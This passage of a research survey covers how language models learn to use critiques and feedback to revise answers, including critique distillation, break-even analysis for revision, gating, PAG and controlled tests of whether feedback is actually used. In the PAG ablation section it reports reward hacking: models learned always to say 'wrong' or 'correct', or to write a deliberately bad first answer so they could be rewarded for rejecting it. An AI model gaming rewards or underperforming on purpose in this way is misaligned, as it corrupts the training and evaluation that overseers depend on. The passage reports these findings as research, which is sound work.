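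Both methods use a capable critic. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, ask whether a weaker model can help train a stronger one. Their method, on-policy critique distillation, doesn't train on the revision. Instead, two copies of the strong model reread its original answer, and only one has the critique. At each token t, training moves the predictions of the copy without the critique toward those of the other copy, p₀:

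L = mean over answers of Σ KL( p(· | x, y before t) ‖ p₀(· | x, f, y before t) )

If the critique marks a step as wrong, p₀ should give that step a lower probability, and the model learns to do the same.

On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits, the accuracy of Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) rose from 61.6% to a high of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, the accuracy of Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. Jin and colleagues compared each model only with itself before this training, so the results don't show how much the critiques contributed.

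### Choosing which critiques to trust

A misleading critique can produce a bad training signal. Self Distillation keeps every critique and relies on the reward to make a revision less likely if it scores below the average first answer. In Critique-GRPO, GPT-4o rewrites any critique whose verdict disagrees with an automatic check of the answer. That removes wrong verdicts, but a critique that correctly rejects an answer can still place the error in the wrong step.

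Jin and colleagues keep a critique only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a rubric for relevance and usefulness. They added the rubric because a correct revision doesn't show that the critique was responsible. Suppose a model corrects 60% of its wrong answers after a good critique and 30% after a useless one, just by trying again. If one critique in five is good, then of every 100 critiques, 12 good ones and 24 useless ones precede a correct revision, so two thirds of the critiques that pass the answer check are useless.

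The rubric measures whether a critique looks useful, which doesn't show that it changed the outcome. A comment on a correct answer can also pass the filter if the model leaves the answer unchanged. The filter also requires a way to check answers, which a weak supervisor may not have.

A direct test would revise the same draft many times with the critique and many times with an irrelevant one:

effect of f = P(y′ correct | x, y, f) − P(y′ correct | x, y, irrelevant critique)

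Another experiment by Jin and colleagues comes closer to this. They took one critique for each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and reused it on 16 different drafts. The table gives the share of questions with at least one correct final answer:

| Critique reused on all 16 drafts | Questions with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| None (no revision) | 83.8% |
| One that had preceded a harmful flip | 83.3% |
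| One chosen at random | 87.4% |
| One that had preceded a recovery | 92.4% |

Critiques that were followed by a corrected answer also worked better on other drafts, so the outcome is some evidence of their quality. But the questions are multiple choice, and a critique might help just by naming the right option.

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) tests how a critique changes a model's probabilities as the model rereads a flawed answer, using critiques from other problems as a placebo. Jin and colleagues use the same kind of signal for training. Accurate critiques lowered the probability of the answer's text specifically at the error. For a scoring model with 8 billion parameters, a critique that quoted the faulty sentence and explained it shifted the score at the error by −0.79. The quotation alone shifted it by +0.21, in the wrong direction, perhaps because text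 in a prompt becomes easier to repeat. Even the result for the full critique shows only that the model gave the error a lower probability, and it may not have given the right step a higher one.

The critique itself can also be checked. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a prompt that places each error a teacher claims beside the student's numbered steps and the correct answer. This could catch a false claim even when the revision is right.

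### Can the trained model still use a new critique?

A model that answers well without critiques may or may not remain good at using them. The five methods differ in whether they train this ability, and few of the experiments measure it:

| Method | Trains the model to act on a critique? | Evidence after or during training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from text feedback | Yes, by rewarding the revision | Revised answers improved on every task |
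| Critique-GRPO | No, it trains the revision as a first answer | Main results cover only first answers |
| Critique-Guided Distillation | Yes, with supervised targets | Case studies with nonsensical critiques |
| On-policy critique distillation | No, it trains only the copy without the critique | Only first answers |
| DITTO (described below) | Yes, with a separate reward | Benefit from feedback grew on one task |

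Zhang and colleagues report that their models sometimes failed to follow critiques, which they attribute to the models not having been trained to revise. In the case studies by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, the trained model ignored nonsense in critiques that misled the untrained one. That is useful, but a model that ignored all critiques would also have ignored the nonsense.

Song and colleagues provide the clearest measurements. These are the results before and after a critique:

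| Training | Shortest Path | MATH500 (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% → 3.4% | 37.6% → 58.3% |
| GRPO, two attempts with critiques | 38.4% → 83.6% | 52.3% → 69.2% |
| Self Distillation | 83.0% → 89.2% | 54.8% → 72.5% |
| Feedback Modeling | 90.5% → 97.6% | 56.7% → 77.1% |

On Shortest Path, two-attempt GRPO taught the model to benefit from critiques, but its first answers were no better than after one-attempt training. Revising with help and answering alone were separate skills here, and the model needed training in both. On MATH500, critiques eliminated 33% of the model's errors before training, 39% after Self Distillation and 47% after Feedback Modeling. The model therefore kept its ability to use critiques and probably improved it, at least with the critic used in training. When the model trained with Feedback Modeling critiqued its own answers for up to five rounds, its accuracy rose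 further, then leveled off after a few rounds. The researchers report no test with deliberately wrong critiques.

In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train both skills on tasks where the model imitates people. In one task, the model plays a seller who needs $17.30 from a buyer offering less. Early feedback was that the model was dismissive and never proposed a deal the buyer could accept. By step 100, the feedback was that its bonus schemes were too complicated.

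Their model, DITTO, minimizes the sum of two GRPO losses:

L = L_group + L_fb

L_group compares first answers and revisions together, and trains the model to produce the better ones without feedback. L_fb compares revisions only with one another, and rewards the model for responding well when given feedback. Across ten tasks, the average score without feedback was 53.3 before training, 67.8 after ordinary GRPO and 72.6 after DITTO. DITTO beat GRPO on eight of the tasks, though most results come from samples of about 100 items.

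During training on Sotopia, the set of social tasks that includes the haggling, Sun and colleagues also tracked how much higher the revisions scored than the first answers. This gap grew with L_fb, but without it the gap widened early and then shrank. The first answers also stopped improving without L_fb, while they kept improving with it, so the gap probably didn't shrink because there was less left to fix. This suggests that a model can lose some of its ability to benefit from feedback unless training keeps rewarding that ability. But the evidence comes only from Sotopia, and the same small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the feedback and scored the results.

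## How does a model learn when to leave an answer alone?

A corrector that repairs a third of the wrong drafts can greatly improve a weak generator's answers but make a strong generator's answers worse. Some systems therefore learn separately whether to revise a draft.

### When revision breaks even

Let a be the share of drafts that are right, r the recovery rate and h the harm rate. Revision gains correct answers only from the wrong drafts, which are a share 1 − a of the total, and loses them only from the right ones:

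change in accuracy = (1 − a) · r − a · h

The counts from Zhang for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, shown in the first section, give

- a = 230 / 1,319 = 17.4%
- r = 381 / 1,089 = 35.0%
- h = 44 / 230 = 19.1%
- change = 0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191 ≈ 0.256

or 337 more correct answers out of 1,319. Setting the change to zero gives the initial accuracy at which revision breaks even:

a* = r / (r + h) = 0.350 / 0.541 ≈ 65%

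Above 65%, the same two rates lower accuracy. A generator that was right 90% of the time would lose almost 14 points.

This is the main reason a stronger generator makes a corrector riskier. Its remaining errors may also be harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, had three older models correct their own mistakes on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat, which was right 94% of the time, fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5, which was right 66% of the time, fixed 45 of 168 (27%). Thirty errors are too few to establish the difference, but if these rates are accurate, GPT-3.5 would break even if it changed 14% of its correct answers to wrong ones, while DeepSeek-Chat would break even at about 1%.

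A stronger model can still come out ahead if it seldom spoils a right answer. These figures come from the tests by Stav and colleagues on hard multiple-choice questions, with the middle three columns calculated from their counts:

| Model | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34% | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 11% | 8% | 58% | +3.8 |
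| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 88% | +1.1 |

Claude corrected a larger share of its errors than DeepSeek did, but lost the benefit by also changing correct answers. When asked to reconsider its initial clues in the word game Codenames, it changed about 99% of them, and its score fell.

The break-even point is also where repeated revision ends up. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, showed that if r and h stay constant, accuracy after t rounds is

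aₜ = a* − (1 − r − h)ᵗ · (a* − a₀)

At the rates above, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy would rise from 17% to 43%, 55% and then 60% over three rounds, and approach 65% without passing it. A model with the same rates that started at 90% would fall toward 65%. Yang and colleagues used the results of a single round to predict accuracy over five rounds, and their predictions closely matched the measured accuracy of eight models. Constant rates are a strong assumption, though, since the errors that remain after several rounds are probably the hard ones.

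### Never revising, always revising or using a gate

A gate determines, based on a draft, whether to send it for revision. Zhang compared gating with two simpler policies, never revising and always revising, across all 29 models in the study. The tasks were BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, in which a model must judge whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Not every model has a result for every task, so the comparison covers 82 model-task combinations.

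Each gate was a small classifier. Its inputs included the model's confidence in its first answer, the answer's length, and whether the scoring program could read it. The classifier learned from examples in which revision had helped or done harm. The results varied widely:

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
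| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

On BoolQ, the gate turned an 8.5-point loss for Qwen2.5-7B into a 5.2-point gain. For Llama-3.1-8B, almost all of the benefit came from revision itself. For Qwen3-Coder, the gate prevented a 27.6-point gain.

That last gain may have come from the revision prompt pushing Qwen3-Coder toward the more common answer, rather than from better reasoning. Three other models scored exactly 84.77% on Corr2Cause before revision, as they would if each gave the same answer to every question, and Qwen3-Coder's revised score is close to that figure.

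Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. For many of the 82 combinations, the surviving records don't show which settings produced the result or whether the test examples were separate from those used to build the gate. The reported gains from gating could therefore be too high.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. Prompts that pushed the model to switch added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

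### How good does a gate have to be?

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, extended the identity to gates. If a gate sends a share u of the wrong drafts and a share v of the right ones for revision, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · u · r − a · v · h

where r and h now describe only the drafts it sends. Revision pays if

u / v > a · h / [(1 − a) · r]

With Llama's rates and an initial accuracy of 90%, the right-hand side is about 4.9, so the gate would have to send wrong drafts for revision almost five times as often as right ones.

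Chen and colleagues found few cases where a gate could help much. Models with 0.8 or 2 billion parameters changed many answers, but their confidence was a poor guide to which changes would help. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had more informative confidence but rarely changed an answer. For these models, even a perfect gate would have scored at most about 3.6 points higher than the better of always revising and never revising.

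They also found that many apparent recoveries only fixed the format. Revision raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 14.5 points. Only 0.8 of those points came from questions where both the first and revised answers were readable. The rest came from questions where the scoring program couldn't read the first answer, for instance because the model had run out of space before stating it. When the researchers kept the original reasoning and forced the model to finish with a valid letter, the gain shrank to 5.3 points.

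Zhang also counts unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the recoveries in that study may also be corrections to formatting. Llama-3.1-8B's starting score of 17.4% is suspiciously low, given that the Llama 3 model of the same size that Qu and colleagues trained with RISE got 65.6% on its first attempt at GSM8K.

### Predicting what the revision will do

A gate that decides whether to revise a draft can learn to predict either whether the draft is right or whether revision will improve it. These predictions differ because some wrong drafts stay wrong after revision and most right drafts stay right. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Llama 3.1 8B answered trivia questions from memory, then revised each answer after reading five Wikipedia passages.

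The passages helped overall, but they also led the model into errors. For example, the model first answered correctly that Henry VIII's second wife was Anne Boleyn. The top passage confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model changed its answer to her.

To train the gate, the researchers generated both answers to about 135,000 questions and labeled each revision a repair, a harm or neither. A fine-tuned copy of Llama then read the question, draft and passages, but not the revision. It called for a revision if

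P(repair) − P(harm) > threshold

These are the results on 25,870 new questions with one of the three retrieval methods:

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never revise | 47.4% |
| Always revise | 53.7% |
| Gate that predicts whether the draft is right | 54.2% |
| Gate that predicts the effect of revision | 54.9% |
| Perfect choice between draft and revision | 56.7% |
| Learned choice between draft and a fresh answer | 57.1% |

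Predicting the effect worked better by 0.7 points here, but by only 0.2 and 0.3 points with the other two retrieval methods, and those smaller differences could be chance. Across all three methods, the gate allowed about 95% of the repairs but also 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions. The gate relied on the evidence in the passages. When the researchers hid them or replaced them with passages for another question, its gain over always revising fell from more than a point to about 0.2.

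The last row is a problem for correctors in general. A fresh answer is written from the question and passages, without the draft. Always using the fresh answer scored only 49.1%, less than always revising, but fresh answers failed on different questions from the drafts. With all three retrieval methods, a learned choice between the draft and a fresh answer beat even a perfect choice between the draft and its revision. Adding the revision as a third option brought no significant gain.

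### Choosing after the revision

A system can also write the revision first and then have a verifier choose between it and the original answer. The verifier has more information than a gate, but this approach saves no computation because the system has already generated the revision. Havrilla and colleagues used this approach with a trained model that chose among a draft and its global and local revisions.

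Voting can take the place of a trained verifier. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight solutions, critique and correct each one over four rounds, and take the most common answer. A revision may spoil a right answer, but the vote can still be right if most of the other solutions don't make the same mistake. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method scored 81.6% on MATH problems, compared with 79.0% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions and 81.0% when a 32-billion-parameter reward model chose among those eight. Each method used eight solutions, but revising them over four rounds takes far more computation than writing eight plain answers.

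### PAG: checking first, then revising

A model can also learn to make the decision itself. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, trained one model to solve a problem, check its solution step by step, and end with a verdict of "correct" or "wrong". If the verdict is "correct", the model stops. Otherwise it tries again. This resembles S²R, but training starts directly from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, with no supervised examples of checking. (PAG stands for Policy as Generative Verifier.)

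During training, each correct answer and each accurate verdict earns 1 point, and incorrect ones earn 0. A revised answer also gets SCoRe's bonus for progress, but with a weight of 1 instead of 10, so changing a wrong answer to a right one earns an extra point and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses a point.

Four of the possible outcomes show how this works:

| First answer | Verdict | Second answer | Rewards in order |
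|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | None | 1, 1 |
| Right | "Wrong" | Wrong | 1, 0, −1 |
| Wrong | "Wrong" | Right | 0, 1, 2 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | None | 0, 0 |

Jiang and colleagues use each reward to train only the step it was given for, unlike in RLEF. They also compare rewards for answers only with each other, and rewards for verdicts only with each other.

The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems before and after self-correction, including the researchers' own version of SCoRe:

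| Training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% → 52.4% | 28.7% → 26.6% | 76.0% → 76.1% |
| One answer | 61.6% → 62.4% | 32.4% → 32.4% | 79.5% → 80.2% |
| Two answers, no check | 62.1% → 64.0% | 33.3% → 35.4% | 80.0% → 81.2% |
| SCoRe | 61.9% → 63.9% | 32.0% → 35.2% | 79.5% → 81.5% |
| PAG | 62.2% → 65.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% | 80.3% → 82.3% |

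PAG had the best final score each time, by about a point. With Llama 3, its lead came from better first answers, since revision added less than it did with SCoRe.

The model's verdicts improved much more than its answers. After training, the smallest model accepted 91% of its right answers and rejected 66% of its wrong ones, up from 53% and 4%. Some of this improvement probably comes, again, from learning the output format. The SCoRe version of the same model accepted 14% of its right answers and rejected 0.4% of its wrong ones, which makes sense only if it usually gave no usable verdict.

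The PAG model caught about 25 wrong answers per 100 problems, but its final accuracy rose by only three points. Even if it had replaced every right answer it mistakenly rejected with a wrong one, it would have corrected only about a third of the errors it caught, so detecting errors was no longer the main obstacle.

Jiang and colleagues then changed parts of the training:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
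| Revise after every answer | The model soon stopped changing its answers |
| Never revise | Lower final accuracy |
| Let later rewards count toward earlier steps | The verdict was always "wrong" |
| Reward only the last output | The verdict was always "correct" |
| No reward for the first answer | The verdict was almost always "wrong" |

The first failure is the behavior collapse that Kumar and colleagues found. The others come from loopholes in the reward. If a verdict is credited with later rewards, the model can gain by rejecting a right answer, because that leads to another attempt that may be rewarded. If only the last output counts, the model does well by improving its first answer and approving everything. If the first answer gets no reward, the model can learn to write a bad one, get a reward for rejecting it, and then solve the problem properly.

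The bonus and the separate comparison of rewards mattered much less. Together they raised final accuracy from 64.7% to 65.2%, and neither helped alone.

Training a model only to check answers also made it better at solving problems, though less so than full PAG. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly found that training a model to verify answers made it much better at catching and correcting errors as it reasoned, while training it to solve problems barely helped with this. But rewarding a model's verdicts can also make it more lenient. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), tiny models trained with GRPO on multiplication rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. They mostly traded one kind of error for the other, which takes only a small change to the network's last layer.

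### When a harmful flip costs more than a recovery gains

Accuracy treats a recovery and a harmful flip as equally important. A user who would have acted on the right first answer may not. Zhang gives a more general rule, in which a harmful flip costs λ times as much as a recovery gains:

benefit = P(recovery) − λ · P(harmful flip) − cost of the extra computation

Leaving out the cost of computation, the break-even accuracy becomes

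a* = r / (r + λ · h)

With λ = 5, the break-even point for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K drops from 65% to 27%. The model starts at 17% accuracy, so always revising is still worthwhile, and it remains so until λ passes 381/44, or about 8.7.

A higher λ also makes the gate more valuable. Zhang's separate counts suggest that the gate for this model let through 369 of the 381 recoveries and 24 of the 44 harmful flips. With λ = 1, the net benefit is 345 answers, compared with 337 for always revising. With λ = 5, it is 249, compared with 161. Zhang tested only λ = 1, so a gate tuned for a higher λ might block more of the harmful flips.

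## Does a corrector use the feedback or solve the problem again?

A model may correct a wrong answer without using the critique it was given. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) gives the example of a student who subtracts 25 from 82 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and gets 63. A teacher might advise borrowing from the tens. If a language model then answers 57, it may have followed the advice, or ignored it and done the subtraction itself.

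Researchers can tell these apart by changing what the model sees:

| Control | What the model sees | What an equally good result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | The problem and the draft | A second look was enough |
| Fresh attempts at equal cost | Only the problem | Another try was enough |
| Unrelated feedback | The draft and "Find a common denominator" | Any comment would have worked |
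| Feedback about a different error | The draft and "You copied the 25 wrongly" | Knowing that the draft was wrong was enough |

They can also measure adherence directly, by checking whether the revision made the change that the critique asked for.

### Revising without feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, started with good answers to 500 difficult requests, such as programming and mathematics problems. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to make four versions of each answer with planted errors. One such error removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Two prompted models then revised the damaged answers, with and without feedback explaining the fix.

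With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the planted errors, compared with 86.3% without. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the paper's text gives 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without, but one of its tables gives 80.8% and 49.2%. The table's figures fit the separate results for each type of error better. The researchers also tried weaker feedback on a sample of 400 answers:

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
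|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| States that there is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Identifies the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

About a third of the gain came from stating that there was a problem. The small model gained more points, but it had more errors left to fix. For both models, full feedback removed between 60% and 70% of the errors that remained without it. Gemini 3 Flash had planted the errors itself, which may have made them easier for it to find.

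The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 comments from real conversations, excluding personal preferences such as a request to make a recipe vegan. Feedback raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the issue. Its agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.81 on the planted errors but only 0.24 on the real data, so the real-data figures are rough estimates.

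Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared pairs of revisions to choose the better answer. On planted errors, it preferred the large model's revisions made without feedback, by 37.8% to 27.2%, with the rest tied. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the issue. The judge picked that revision this often:

| Data | Large model's revisions | Small model's revisions |
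|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 54.6% | 80.9% |
| Real user feedback | 34% | 54% |

Human agreement on the real data was weak, so some revisions labeled as fixes may not have fixed anything, and the judge may have been right to reject them. The result on planted errors is harder to dismiss. There, the judge failed to pick the large model's correct revision almost half the time.

One reason may be that models are worse at judging errors they can't fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it picked the correct one 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72.2% for errors it needed feedback to fix. Revisions written without feedback also made relatively more changes to style, which seemed to make the judge more likely to pick them.

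A preference test can therefore miss the effect of feedback. This may also help explain why human comments changed readers' preferences so little in the experiments by Scheurer and colleagues.

### Fresh attempts at equal cost

A revision may succeed only because it gives the model another chance at the problem. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) compared writing and repairing programs with writing the same total number from scratch. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each one once, its success rate was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, the ratio was 0.97. Repair worked better when the model started from a variety of drafts.

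The quality of the feedback made a larger difference. Sixteen participants commented on 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. With their comments, 52.6% of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% when it used its own explanations. Only two of the 80 human comments contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was not just copying solutions. GPT-4's own explanations were clearly wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with seven of the 80 human comments. These results suggest that GPT-4 could use good feedback but often failed to produce it.

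Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing a failed program. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder had up to eight more attempts at basic Python problems they had failed:

| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
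| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |

The test output seems to help the smallest model by 12.2 points compared with no retries, but the model does 6.1 points worse with it than with fresh attempts. Showing models the test output was never significantly better than only telling them that their program had failed. When the models could see their failed programs, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. Seeing a failed program did less harm to models that wrote better programs to begin with.

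*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) also tested small code models, but found that showing them failed code with the results of running it worked better than showing the same code with uninformative text. This benefit only offset the harm of showing the code. Repair with those results and fresh attempts each solved 26 cases, but only six were solved by both. Repairs and fresh attempts may therefore suit different problems, although two sets of random attempts would also differ somewhat.

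None of these models had special training in repair. Gehring and colleagues trained models with RLEF, which rewards the final program after several attempts with test feedback. These models scored higher when they used feedback than when they wrote fresh programs. The advantage carried over from competitive programming to two sets of more basic problems. On one of them, MBPP+, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.1% with feedback and 57.0% with the same number of fresh programs, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 72.2% and 67.6%.

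The RLEF paper also trained models to write a single program without feedback. On the competitive programming problems, three fresh programs from the larger of these models scored 27.3%, while RLEF scored 40.1% with up to three attempts. A mismatch between training and testing therefore doesn't explain RLEF's advantage. But the comparison counts programs rather than tokens, so it leaves out the tokens used to read earlier attempts and test output.

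### Extra practice as an explanation

A similar control can be used in training. A model that practices repairing programs also gets more practice with hard problems, and this alone might improve it. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, tested this during reinforcement learning. Whenever a program failed, they created an extra training prompt containing the problem, the failed program and a summary of the test results without the test inputs or expected outputs. In the resample-only control, the model got the same number of extra attempts but saw only the problem.

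These are the shares of failed programs that the models repaired in one try on LiveCodeBench:

| Training | 32 billion parameters, reasoning only | 32 billion, with programming tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 22.2% | 20.3% |
| Extra fresh attempts | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| Extra repair attempts | 28.1% | 21.2% |

In the reasoning-only setting, repair practice helped and extra fresh attempts did not. With tools, the differences were no larger than the variation between evaluations. Zheng and colleagues call the evidence exploratory. Only the repair-trained model had practiced with the prompt used in this test, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the format. The control omitted both the failed program and the test summary, so it also doesn't show which part of the prompt the model learned to use.

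### Feedback from an unrelated problem

Gehring and colleagues gave their trained models test output from a faulty solution to a different problem. The models then repaired far fewer programs, which is good evidence that they had been using the real output. Their final programs were also less likely to be correct, and the drop grew as the models got more attempts. But the chance that at least one of ten conversations would succeed fell only slightly. Training seems to have taught the models both to use test output and to try a greater variety of programs.

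This test can't measure exactly how much the real output helped, because false output may be worse than none. The conversation still ended when a program passed the public tests, so the model could also infer from a request for another attempt that the last one had failed. In a separate experiment, withholding the test output during training significantly worsened performance.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested two models on difficult theorems in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs. They did not train either model further. For each theorem, they took one of the model's failed proofs and varied what appeared in the prompt, with four attempts each time:

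| What the model saw | Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters (167 theorems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion (137 theorems) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the theorem | 45 proved | 34 proved |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the correct error message | 40 | 12 |
| Its failed proof and a random message from another theorem | 26 | 16 |
| Its failed proof and a similar message from another theorem | 27 | 12 |
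| The correct error message, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| A random message, without the proof | 39 | 32 |
| A failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Qwen used the content of the error message when it could also see the failed proof. It solved 13 more theorems with the correct message than with a wrong message of the same general type and length, but it did no better than starting again. The message mainly offset the harm from seeing the failed proof, as in *Falsification, Not Exposure*.

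Most of the benefit came from 50 theorems where the failed proof used an outdated version of Lean. Qwen proved 25 of these with the correct message and 15 with a similar but wrong one. On the rest, the difference was small enough to be chance. This shows that Qwen can respond to one kind of correction, but this ability may not extend to errors in the mathematics.

DeepSeek-Prover did not benefit from the correct message. Many of its errors involved names that had changed in newer versions of the Lean library, so it may have been unable to supply the new ones. When given only its failed proof, it also copied that proof exactly in 60.8% of attempts.

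Over longer runs, repair also needed much longer prompts, averaging about 9,100 tokens compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. On a separate set of 11 theorems, Qwen succeeded within 64 attempts 44.5% of the time when given its earlier proofs and their error messages, compared with an estimated 62.8% for fresh attempts. With so few theorems, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that repair justified the extra tokens.

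Unrelated errors can also serve as a control in training. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) trained one small set of added weights on errors from failed programs and another on the same material with the errors assigned to the wrong tasks. The model solved eight test cases with the first set, the same number as without added weights, and ten with the second. Training on correctly matched errors brought no measurable benefit, but the test was too small to rule out an effect.

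### Feedback about a different error

Unrelated feedback is often easy to recognize. Feedback about the right problem but the wrong mistake is a harder test, and Do and colleagues built one from mathematical misconceptions. They told seven models to act as students who had given a particular wrong answer. A teacher then addressed the misconception behind that answer, addressed a different one from the same area of mathematics, or said only that the answer was wrong. These are the shares of arithmetic problems on which four of the models switched to the correct answer:

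| Model | Relevant feedback | Feedback about a different misconception | "Wrong" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 96% | 94% | 93% |

The researchers summarize the differences as a selective flip score,

S = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

where the three terms are the rates of switching after relevant, mismatched and generic feedback. The score for gpt-oss-120B is only 0.02. In one case, a large Qwen model received advice about the wrong misconception but corrected itself by pointing out that absolute values can't be negative. That point appeared only in the relevant feedback, which it had not seen.

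A simulated student that reaches the right answer despite bad advice has failed, because a real student would keep the misconception until someone addressed it. The same behavior is desirable in a corrector, but it means that a strong model's success on problems it can solve alone is almost no evidence that it uses feedback. The test is more informative on problems that the model can't solve alone.

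Do and colleagues then trained two of the smaller models to respond selectively, using supervised examples in which students corrected themselves only after relevant feedback. Training on these examples raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen's score by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems, and further reinforcement learning improved the score in most settings. The training also helped on a dataset the models had not trained on. The 8-billion-parameter Llama improved by only 0.09 on a set with more closely related misconceptions.

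Models can therefore learn to distinguish relevant feedback from plausible alternatives. But the same reward would be a poor choice for training a corrector, because it penalizes correct answers when the feedback is vague or mistaken.

In a smaller follow-up, *AdaTutor* (2026) used a simulated student with a record of the skills it lacked. Across 40 cases, the record changed only after relevant feedback, not after a request to try again or advice about another skill. The study could therefore check what the student had supposedly learned as well as its answer.

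### Measuring whether the revision followed the critique

The simplest direct measure is whether a useful critique changes the next answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, using copies of gpt-oss-120B in two setups. In one, a reviewer sent comments to a separate solver, and in the other, three copies discussed a shared answer that all of them had to approve.

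The separate reviewer's warnings pointed to real errors 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% in the group. But its useful critiques changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time and led to a correct answer 5.1% of the time. In the group, useful critiques changed the next answer 93.5% of the time and led to a correct answer 28.6% of the time. Requiring the solver to acknowledge the critique lowered final accuracy, while putting the critique directly into the solver's working context helped somewhat.

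A changed answer is weak evidence that the model followed the feedback, since the model may have changed something else. In one case from *Seq@K* (2026), a user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant, and the feedback was that the model should have declined this off-topic question. Each revision still answered it and changed only the suggested way to earn money, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then commissions.

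One study measured adherence to feedback across four benchmarks by having Claude Opus 5.5 check each revision against each piece of feedback. Revisions that addressed some of the feedback succeeded more often than those that addressed none. But many that addressed all of it still failed, sometimes because they broke a requirement that the previous answer had met. Adherence and accuracy therefore need separate scores, and TAISCORE's judge rates adherence separately. Even a high adherence score doesn't prove that the feedback caused the change, because the model might have made the same change without it.

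### Which trained models have passed?

The next table combines these results with earlier ones. "Yes" means the real feedback led to better results than the control, and a dash means these experiments provide no result.

| Trained model | No feedback | Fresh attempts | Unrelated feedback | Different error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLEF, from Gehring and colleagues | Yes, in training | Yes | Yes | – |
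| *Goedel-Prover-V2* | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| *REFINER* | Yes | – | Yes | – |
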